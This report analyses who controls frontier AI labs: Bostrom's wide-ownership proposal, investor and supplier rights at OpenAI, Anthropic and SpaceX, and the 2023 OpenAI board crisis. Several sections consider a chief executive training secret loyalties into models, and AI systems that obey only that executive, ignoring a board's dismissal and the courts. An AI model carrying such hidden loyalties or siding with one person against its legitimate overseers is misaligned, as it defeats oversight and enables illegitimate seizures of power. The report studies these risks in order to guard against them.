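Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary American company, AGI Corp. Anyone can buy its Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry 10 votes and Class C shares carry 1,000, and the company might sell these only to citizens of countries that accept the responsible AI framework. Founders could receive some of the Class C shares. No country could own more than, say, 20% of the company.

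Some of AGI Corp's data centres would be abroad, so the American government couldn't seize all of them. Bostrom also suggests giving a group of countries cryptographic keys to the data centres inside the United States. These centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages, so two-thirds of the countries acting together, but no single one, could shut them down.

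He leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. With only one, governments might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals.

In June 2025, Bostrom thought the world already roughly resembled his model. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were publicly traded at the time, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. The world has since moved closer to the model, as Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have gone public, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

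### How owners could stop a chief executive

Suppose Tern, the invented lab, belongs mostly to Ines Brandt. A chief executive who wants to train a secret loyalty into the defence ministry's models has only one important owner to persuade or deceive. Now suppose Tern belongs to a teachers' pension fund in Canada, several governments' investment funds, a global health charity and two million savers. The chief executive would find it very hard to offer all of them a share of the power, and most would have no use for it.

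Self-interest should also turn outside shareholders against a chief executive who tries to rise above the law. A share is worth something only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and someone who can ignore the courts can ignore shareholders too. Bostrom similarly argues that rich and powerful owners would resist a government's attempt to nationalise an AI company, because it might undermine the property rights that protect their own interests. He compares this with multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when building expensive infrastructure in countries with an uncertain rule of law.

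Outside owners' most direct power is to elect a board that will dismiss the chief executive, and owners who agree on little else could still agree to do that. They can also sue. If the lab is a public benefit corporation, Bostrom expects that even foreign governments could take it to an American court for failing to advance its stated mission.

Outside owners need information before they can restrain a lab's leaders. Bostrom lists the reasons AI companies had stayed private, including disclosure rules, extra scrutiny, whistleblower provisions, activist investors, lawsuits and the possible loss of founders' control. Nearly all of these help outsiders learn what a chief executive is doing or interfere with it, so anyone worried about power grabs should count them as benefits, even though they are drawbacks for the company.

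Some of Bostrom's suggestions for making a listing more attractive would therefore weaken the safeguard. He mentions special share classes that keep founders in control, exemptions from securities rules, and listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands to minimise disclosure.

Small shareholders rarely investigate anything, because each would bear the full cost and get only a tiny part of the benefit. This is less of a problem at a company as large as a frontier lab. If an investigation costs $10 million and prevents a scandal that would wipe $100 billion off Tern's value, it pays for itself for anyone who owns more than 0.01% of the company. Shareholders would have much more trouble knowing that there was something to investigate. A secret loyalty might cost very little to train into a model, so it probably wouldn't show up in the accounts, and an employee who reported it would be more useful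 to shareholders than an auditor.

### Why Bostrom prefers companies to a state project

The best-known alternative is a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. The government alone would then decide what to do with AGI. Under Bostrom's model, the company and the government would each have to agree, which he calls a "dual veto". He also thinks a company is more exposed to public view than a project run by the security services. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president.

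Other proposals would have many governments run a single project together. It could be modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave each member votes roughly in proportion to its investment and use. Bostrom expects such projects to be slow to set up and to need a lot of public money, and today's AI companies would probably oppose them. A project with staff from all over the world would also struggle to keep its models from being stolen. Because only governments could invest in an Intelsat-style project, rich individuals would have no stake in defending it.

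He accepts that some countries might see a treaty organisation as more legitimate than an American company, and might not want the United States to tax their share of the profits. He tentatively prefers the corporate model, largely because it is available now. Companies, shares and courts already exist, and governments could add a treaty later.

The dual veto is a good safeguard against a president or a chief executive acting alone, but it does nothing if they act together. Bostrom's plan might even make this easier. He expects AI to advance faster than officials can write rules for it, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, sometimes including the president, and perhaps government representatives inside the company. These arrangements would be very useful to a president and a chief executive who were planning a power grab, and the other shareholders might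 be the only people left to object.

### Ownership follows wealth

People without savings can't buy shares, so wide ownership would mostly mean ownership by the rich. Bostrom replies that ownership of an American state project would be even more unequal, as measured by the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. When a fraction *p* of the population shares everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, so the coefficient for a state project would be about 0.96 even if it belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population.

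Taxes on AI profits would spread the gains further, and Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

This is a reasonable defence of how the model would distribute money, but a much weaker defence of how it would distribute power. Control depends on votes, and Bostrom's example separates votes from profits. If founders held Class C shares with 1,000 votes each and everyone else held Class A shares with one vote each, the founders would need only about 0.1% of the shares to outvote all the other owners. Bostrom says these numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. Real labs have not done this. At Anthropic, for example, one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure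 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Even where every share has one vote, most savers don't cast their votes themselves. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also make decisions for many other people, but few savers choose a fund for the way it votes. This concentration could help stop a power grab, because three managers can organise against a chief executive much faster than millions of savers can, but it would also leave the chief executive with fewer people to win over.

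### Shareholders may want speed

Investors usually want a lab to release profitable products before its competitors do. Bostrom accepts that profit would strongly influence a lab, and that a lab which held back a harmful product might lose the business to another. But he replies that American law already gives directors considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, and gives directors of a public benefit corporation more. He also argues that AGI would change the world shareholders live in, so they should care about more than dividends. Finally, he suggests that investors who are unsure which lab will win buy shares in every leading one, which would reduce their losses when one of them slows down.

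These replies don't help much if only some labs have cautious owners. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in *Management Science*, models funders who will give up profit to make AGI safe. It assumes that safe products are possible, and still concludes that the funders couldn't minimise the harm, because for-profit firms could release unrestricted products. Similarly, the shareholders of one lab can restrain its chief executive but not a rival's.

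A single company would face less pressure to hurry and would have time for safety work. But its chief executive would have an enormous lead, and the government couldn't use other labs' models to check the company's models for hidden loyalties. Having several companies looks safer for preventing power grabs.

### Company law and political power

The most serious objection is that shareholders' powers might fail just when they were needed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note whose conclusions are weakly held, considers what would happen if AI improved so quickly that the first organisation to build AGI became, in effect, a world government. If the AI obeyed a company's chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it obeyed the company's normal decision-making bodies, the chief executive might still outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude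 with them, or "simply start ignoring their demands".

A chief executive can't normally ignore a dismissal, because other people act on it. Staff stop taking orders, banks stop honouring the executive's signature, and a court can enforce the board's decision. If AI did the staff's work and obeyed only the chief executive, the dismissal might have no effect inside the lab. The shareholders would then need the police or the army to enforce it, and the AI systems those forces used might be secretly loyal to the chief executive.

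Human staff don't always side with the board either. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). It also isn't always clear which decisions belong to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

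Forethought adds that if the chief executive did obey the shareholders, the largest of them would control something like a world government, and they are probably a small fraction of society. It favours a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, under a temporary agreement that they would renegotiate later, because the other governments could oppose any member that became authoritarian.

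However, the note also describes a private company as the least likely kind of organisation to become a world government. The company's own government has far more force, and can monitor the company and take it over if necessary. Bostrom's second element is designed to make that kind of takeover harder. Overseas data centres and foreign-held keys would protect a lab from a president who wanted its AI for a power grab, but they would also protect a lab leader attempting a power grab from a legitimate government trying to stop it. Bostrom would let the government regulate the company and even halt its research, but a government that couldn't seize the machines might struggle to enforce its orders.

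Bostrom intends his model for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and expects people to need something different afterwards. He also admits that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the character and competence of the people in charge. Wide ownership is therefore most useful early on, while a lab still depends on its staff, banks and the courts. It could hinder a chief executive who was preparing a power grab, but would probably do little against one who already had an obedient AI workforce.

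### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement is about four questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, investors could have real control over a lab today and still lose all of it once its leader had taken power.

| Question | Lab leaders will need few allies | Financiers and allies decide who can seize power | Wide ownership restrains lab leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
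| Does outside money carry control over a lab? | Only until the lab has very capable AI | Yes, when money or computing capacity is scarce | Yes, if many owners have real votes |
| Do political money and media supply what insiders lack? | For now, but AI could soon do the same work | Yes, because labs have little political power of their own | Perhaps, but owners would use their influence to defend property rights |
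| Does the patron keep a hold on the leader afterwards? | No, because the leader can replace every ally | Yes, if the patron owns something the leader can't seize or replace | Yes, while courts still enforce shareholders' rights |
| Can law detect and block the alliance? | Probably not, if only a few people and an AI know about it | Sometimes, because payments and contracts leave records | Yes, through disclosure, whistleblowers and lawsuits |

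## What rights investors and cloud providers hold over frontier labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders, but their contracts and securities filings show that very little of this money bought voting rights. The largest backers instead have rights to use a lab's models, take a share of its revenue, learn about its business, and collect payment for computing capacity the lab never uses. None of these rights lets a backer dismiss a chief executive, though some would let it seriously damage the lab.

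### What the FTC found in the early partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC's staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had by then invested more than $20 billion in the two labs. Besides claims on the labs' profits or revenue, the staff found four kinds of right:

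- **Consultation and control.** A cloud company could have a right to discuss certain business decisions with the lab, and sometimes a degree of control over them.
- **Exclusivity.** Some terms restricted the lab's freedom to work with the cloud company's competitors.
- **Spending commitments.** The lab had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.
- **Access to technology and information.** The cloud company could get the lab's models and other intellectual property, along with financial and technical information that outsiders couldn't see.

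The staff worried that the partnerships could reduce competition by making it expensive for a lab to change cloud companies and harder for other developers to get computing capacity and engineers.

Of the four, consultation rights give investors the best chance of stopping a power grab, because investors who hear about a decision early can object to it. But a chief executive planning a power grab would not consult them about it. Spending commitments tie the lab and the investor together more closely. Much of the investor's money comes back as payment for computing, so the lab runs its models on the investor's machines.

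### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when the company had built AGI, so a handful of directors could have denied OpenAI's biggest backer access to the company's most powerful technology.

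Two later agreements removed most of that power. The companies announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) and amended them in April 2026:

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 32.5%, ignoring the latest funding rounds | About 27% | No change in terms |
| Model licence | Until 2030, for technology short of AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
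| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | OpenAI pays until an expert panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |
| Cloud | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion more of its cloud services | OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel checks | The revenue share no longer depends on AGI |

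None of these versions let Microsoft elect OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints them. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board for a few months, until it gave up the position in July 2024. It still had strong bargaining power in 2025, because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology may matter more than its shares. Someone plotting a power grab from inside a lab would want exclusive access to the best models, and a licence gives a second company access to them. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI treated models that OpenAI used only internally as part of its confidential research. Microsoft's rights to that research would last until an expert panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In principle, Microsoft could use these rights to examine a model for secret loyalties,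 but it would first need a reason to suspect them. The rights would also end at about the point when an obedient AI workforce became possible, and while they lasted, Microsoft's own leaders could misuse the models.

Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing has weakened with each revision of their agreement. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it moved to a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right nine months later and got a longer licence and a very large order in return. Microsoft thus exchanged some of its power to obstruct OpenAI for more certain income, as one would expect of a company that mainly wanted a return on its investment.

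### Who votes at Anthropic

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
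| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. When the founders agree among themselves, they can fill those three seats without anyone else's support, and public shareholders can't choose any directors. In its filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic tells public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

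If most of the founders can't agree, however, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide the result. Amazon and Google still couldn't vote, but their shares normally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A billionaire could therefore buy Amazon's stake and acquire votes that Amazon never had. Those votes could decide a result only when the founders were deadlocked, and the trust would still elect four directors.

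The trust is meant to be independent of investors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors after notifying a committee of the board. One of the five seats was vacant at the time of the filing. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Neither Amazon nor a wealthy individual can buy a seat, so either would have to win over the trustees to influence the trust.

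Anthropic's structure protects well against a hostile investor, but its protection is much weaker against founders who have their employees' support. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and outside shareholders have no votes to stop them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

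### Amazon's 12% cap and 14.6% stake

According to press reports, Amazon's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12%, yet Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the stock market listing. These figures seem contradictory.

The cap applies to Amazon's $6.2 billion of convertible notes, which can turn into about 1.84 billion shares. About 293 million of those shares were issued at the listing. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a close reading of the final prospectus, reports that the other 1.55 billion remain as notes, which convert later if there is room under the cap. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

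The 14.6% is Amazon's 1.94 billion shares divided by the 13.22 billion outstanding after the offering and the private sale. The cap almost certainly uses a larger total. Even without the newly converted notes, Amazon would have had about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of those outstanding, so a cap based on the outstanding shares would have stopped any notes from converting. The larger total presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options. Cape Fear Advisors' widest count is 18.14 billion shares. Subtracting Amazon's unconverted notes leaves 16.59 billion, of which Amazon has 11.7%.

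Google's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, and it owns 13.4%. But each investor can waive its own cap, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic. The non-voting shares limit what each investor can decide, so Amazon could own 23.6% of the company and still have no say in choosing directors.

Non-voting shares also make the relationship less visible. A prospectus has sections on a company's principal shareholders and its dealings with people connected to it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that these sections of Anthropic's prospectus leave out Amazon and Google, the company's largest investor-suppliers, because inclusion depends on voting shares.

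### Money that arrives in stages

Suppliers' contracts give them rights beyond those attached to their shares. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request until the end of 2030. Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and other conditions depend on Anthropic's computing agreements with third parties. The amount still available fell to $10 billion when Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

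Amazon's contract offers Anthropic another $15 billion in $5 billion instalments. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and has already paid half.

These conditions push Anthropic to grow and to use its investors' hardware, but they don't give Google or Amazon a say over what Anthropic's models do. A threat to withhold the remaining money would now be fairly weak, because the $25 billion that Google and Amazon have yet to provide is only about a fifth of what Anthropic raised in November.

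When the notes Amazon holds fall due, it can also subtract what Anthropic owes from certain payments that Amazon owes Anthropic. This right, called *set-off*, would protect Amazon from a default if Anthropic ran short of cash, but it wouldn't help Amazon give orders to Anthropic's management.

### Broadcom's notes and unpaid rent

Broadcom designs AI chips and leases them to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes rent every quarter. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion of this rent from Broadcom by issuing notes instead of paying cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Broadcom never pays out the loan in cash, so Anthropic can't spend it on anything else. But the arrangement does leave Anthropic with more of its own cash to spend.

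The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, but notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%. Interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used a note to pay $1 billion of rent, it would owe about $1.093 billion a year later at the normal rate and $1.136 billion at the higher one. The penalty is steep, but the extra $43 million is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

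Losing the chips would be far worse. Anthropic's supplier contracts also set out what happens if rent goes unpaid, and the owner of leased equipment can normally take it back if the renter defaults. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new entity that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, so Broadcom won't own all the chips itself. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing the money, and Broadcom is guaranteeing part of the chips' future value.

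Anthropic also benefits from Broadcom's reputation with lenders. Before Anthropic went public, Semafor reported on a similar deal in which Broadcom backed $31 billion of debt. Lenders wanted 4.75% to 5% interest on that part, but were discussing 8.75% to 9% on $4.6 billion that depended on Anthropic's credit alone. On $31 billion, a four-point difference is about $1.2 billion a year. A supplier could make Anthropic's expansion much more expensive by refusing to back future deals, even if it left all of Anthropic's existing chips running.

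### Musk's control of SpaceX

xAI's owner has a simpler structure. Musk's ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, and as long as he also has most of the votes overall, he elects the rest too, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's founders have separated votes from ownership more than Musk has, since their special share has no claim on profits. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

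At Anthropic, a majority of the founders must agree on how to use their share, and the trust elects most of the directors, whereas Musk can choose SpaceX's directors without anyone's agreement. This difference matters because an outside investor who discovered that Musk was misusing xAI's models could sue, sell its shares or go to the authorities, but would have no realistic way to vote him out. Wide share ownership has therefore done very little to restrain him.

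### What a supplier could do by withholding capacity

The investors who hold votes at a lab may not be the ones it depends on most. Anthropic would struggle without Amazon's data centres, although Amazon has no votes there. Losing any one of its public investors, who do have votes, would barely affect it.

SpaceX has the clearest way to exploit this dependence. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, up from the $1.25 billion agreed earlier in 2026. Either company can cancel the contracts on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

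If that is right, a shortage of computing capacity strengthens SpaceX's position, because Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement and SpaceX could easily find another tenant. But SpaceX also has revenue to lose, since one customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

Anthropic depends heavily on short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion on short-term contracts. Short-term capacity costs more than long-term capacity, so it was probably less than half of what Anthropic used. Anthropic plans to replace it with long-term capacity, but some of that may arrive late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding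 finance, or come with a right to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027, many months after SpaceX could give notice.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are less free to withdraw. Anthropic has promised each of them a minimum amount of spending, and it can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A cloud company that openly refused to provide capacity would risk giving Anthropic grounds to end its contract. Amazon would be risking at least $110 billion of business, as well as the value of its Anthropic shares. Those shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), so every 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion.

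Delaying a lab's computing capacity would be safer for a supplier than refusing to provide it. Data centres and chips are often late, so a supplier could put another customer first and blame the builders. Anthropic has warned investors that cloud companies might favour competitors in which they have also invested. Even a modest shortage visibly affects a lab's customers. In a November 2026 survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. The survey provides no evidence that suppliers caused those limits on purpose.

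Cloud companies can also put pressure on Anthropic's sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each its shareholder, supplier, sales channel and competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Sales through their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The arrangements also let the three companies see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its inquiry, said in November 2026 that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

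Smaller suppliers are in a much weaker position. The cloud company Lambda probably depends on Anthropic more than the reverse, and Anthropic may be able to cancel their $34.9 billion contract because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site.

A supplier could use this power for or against a power grab. If Amazon learned that a lab's chief executive was training secretly loyal models, it could cut off the lab's machines and force a crisis within days. Amazon's leaders could also support the plot by giving the lab extra capacity without asking what it was for. A president who wanted a lab to cooperate could threaten its suppliers, which have many other government contracts to lose. But cutting off the machines works only while the lab can't move to others, and only if the supplier knows what the lab is doing, which it doesn't automatically learn from renting out chips.

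### Signs that a supplier was using its leverage

The suppliers' contracts show what they could do but, as Zinner notes, not that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic. The evidence would be better if a supplier gave notice or fell behind on deliveries shortly after a lab had refused an unrelated request, especially if other customers with similar contracts received their capacity on time. The lab's concession would also matter. Any supplier might ask for a higher price in a shortage, but a board seat, access to an unreleased model or a change in the lab's safety rules would be much harder to explain as ordinary business.

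The SpaceX deal shows why price alone is poor evidence that a provider took advantage of a lab. Between June and October 2026, the monthly payment rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. SpaceX might have taken advantage of Anthropic's need, but an ordinary negotiation explains the changes just as well, because Anthropic also bought more capacity and got a longer period in which SpaceX couldn't leave.

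Outsiders relying on public filings would find it hard to tell the difference. Anthropic blacked out the chip prices, Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity targets in the contracts it published. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 separate relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. Internal messages about why a delivery was late would reveal far more, but companies rarely publish those unless a court or regulator forces them to.

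## Investors against the board at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without consulting the investors who had funded most of the company's work. It had the legal right to do so, and the investors had no vote. Four days later, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

This dispute set formal authority against outside money more directly than any other at a frontier lab. It is also unusually well documented, because Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and his lawyers submitted many private messages to the court. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

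### Who had authority in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them profits up to a cap. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

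Microsoft had no board seat and no veto over the choice of chief executive, but it had a contractual right to block other major decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, describes a 2019 memo on the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Investors voted in proportion to their contributions. Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions by itself.

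Microsoft also had a lot to lose. GeekWire reported from the trial that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of its core AI development to the lab. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment.

The prospect of further investment from Microsoft was already influencing OpenAI's priorities, without any vote. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, testified that in 2022 Altman thought OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response.

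### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said in a deposition that he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

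By Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors had agreed to fire Altman. They told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. At noon in California on Friday, the directors told Altman he was fired and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. OpenAI's head of research resigned that evening.

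On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was ready to file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including money to match the shares OpenAI had promised them.

The directors also sought outside help. They met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. At another meeting, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission.

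On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video platform Twitch. That night, Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. More than 750 of them, nearly the whole company, eventually signed it, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Some investors were considering suing the board, according to a news report cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and outside advocates.

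Many employees had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Investors were unlikely to pay that price if the staff left.

The two sides negotiated over a new board on Tuesday 21 November, and late that night, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on. Altman didn't regain his board seat until 2024.

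### Why the board gave way

The investors' formal options were poor. They couldn't remove a director, and a lawsuit would have been slow and hard to win because the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff worked much faster because the board risked losing employees it couldn't replace.

The estimated $25 billion comes to about $33 million for each person who signed the letter. Employees who resigned would normally have given up valuable shares, but Microsoft was prepared to make up the loss. The offer also helped with a coordination problem like the one Singh describes among soldiers in a coup. Few people want to resign alone or be left behind in an empty company. Once hundreds of colleagues had signed and all had somewhere to go, each could expect the others to leave.

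But Microsoft didn't start the revolt. Before Nadella made his offer public, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the employees' letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff therefore put pressure on employees who doubted Altman as well as those who admired him.

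The directors made this worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. Yet the board had Sutskever's memo, and screenshots from Murati, who later said under oath that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Publishing parts of the memo or screenshots might have persuaded some employees to stay.

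It might also have backfired. Sutskever admitted that he had believed many of Murati's claims without checking them. Murati was discussing Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The threat of mass resignation was probably decisive in getting Altman reinstated. Without it, Microsoft would have had a licence to OpenAI's existing models and a serious grievance, but no obvious way to bring him back. The staff might still have followed Altman to a start-up or a rival lab if Microsoft had not offered to hire them, though no one else had an offer ready so quickly.

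Microsoft had another possible source of leverage, because it supplied OpenAI's computing. Asked at the trial whether the technology could become powerful without substantial capital, Sutskever replied, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The directors must have known that Microsoft could make their position impossible. But the messages GeekWire describes contain no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. Musk's lawyers chose those exhibits to support their case and would have had every reason to include such a threat.

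This outcome depended on OpenAI needing several hundred employees it couldn't replace. If AI did most of a lab's research, a patron's offer to hire everyone who left would be a much weaker threat.

### Whether Microsoft was in charge

A *principal* has someone else act on its behalf and can normally give that person instructions. An ally helps for its own reasons and may have no authority. The text messages about the new board contain some evidence that Microsoft was a principal and some that it was an ally.

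On the Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, did in March 2024.

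Microsoft had a lot of influence for a company with no vote, but it didn't always get its way. Smith thought Summers was "too risky", but Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Summers got the seat. Nadella also testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions. Nadella had a reason to play down his influence, since Musk was suing Microsoft, but the exchange about Summers supports his account.

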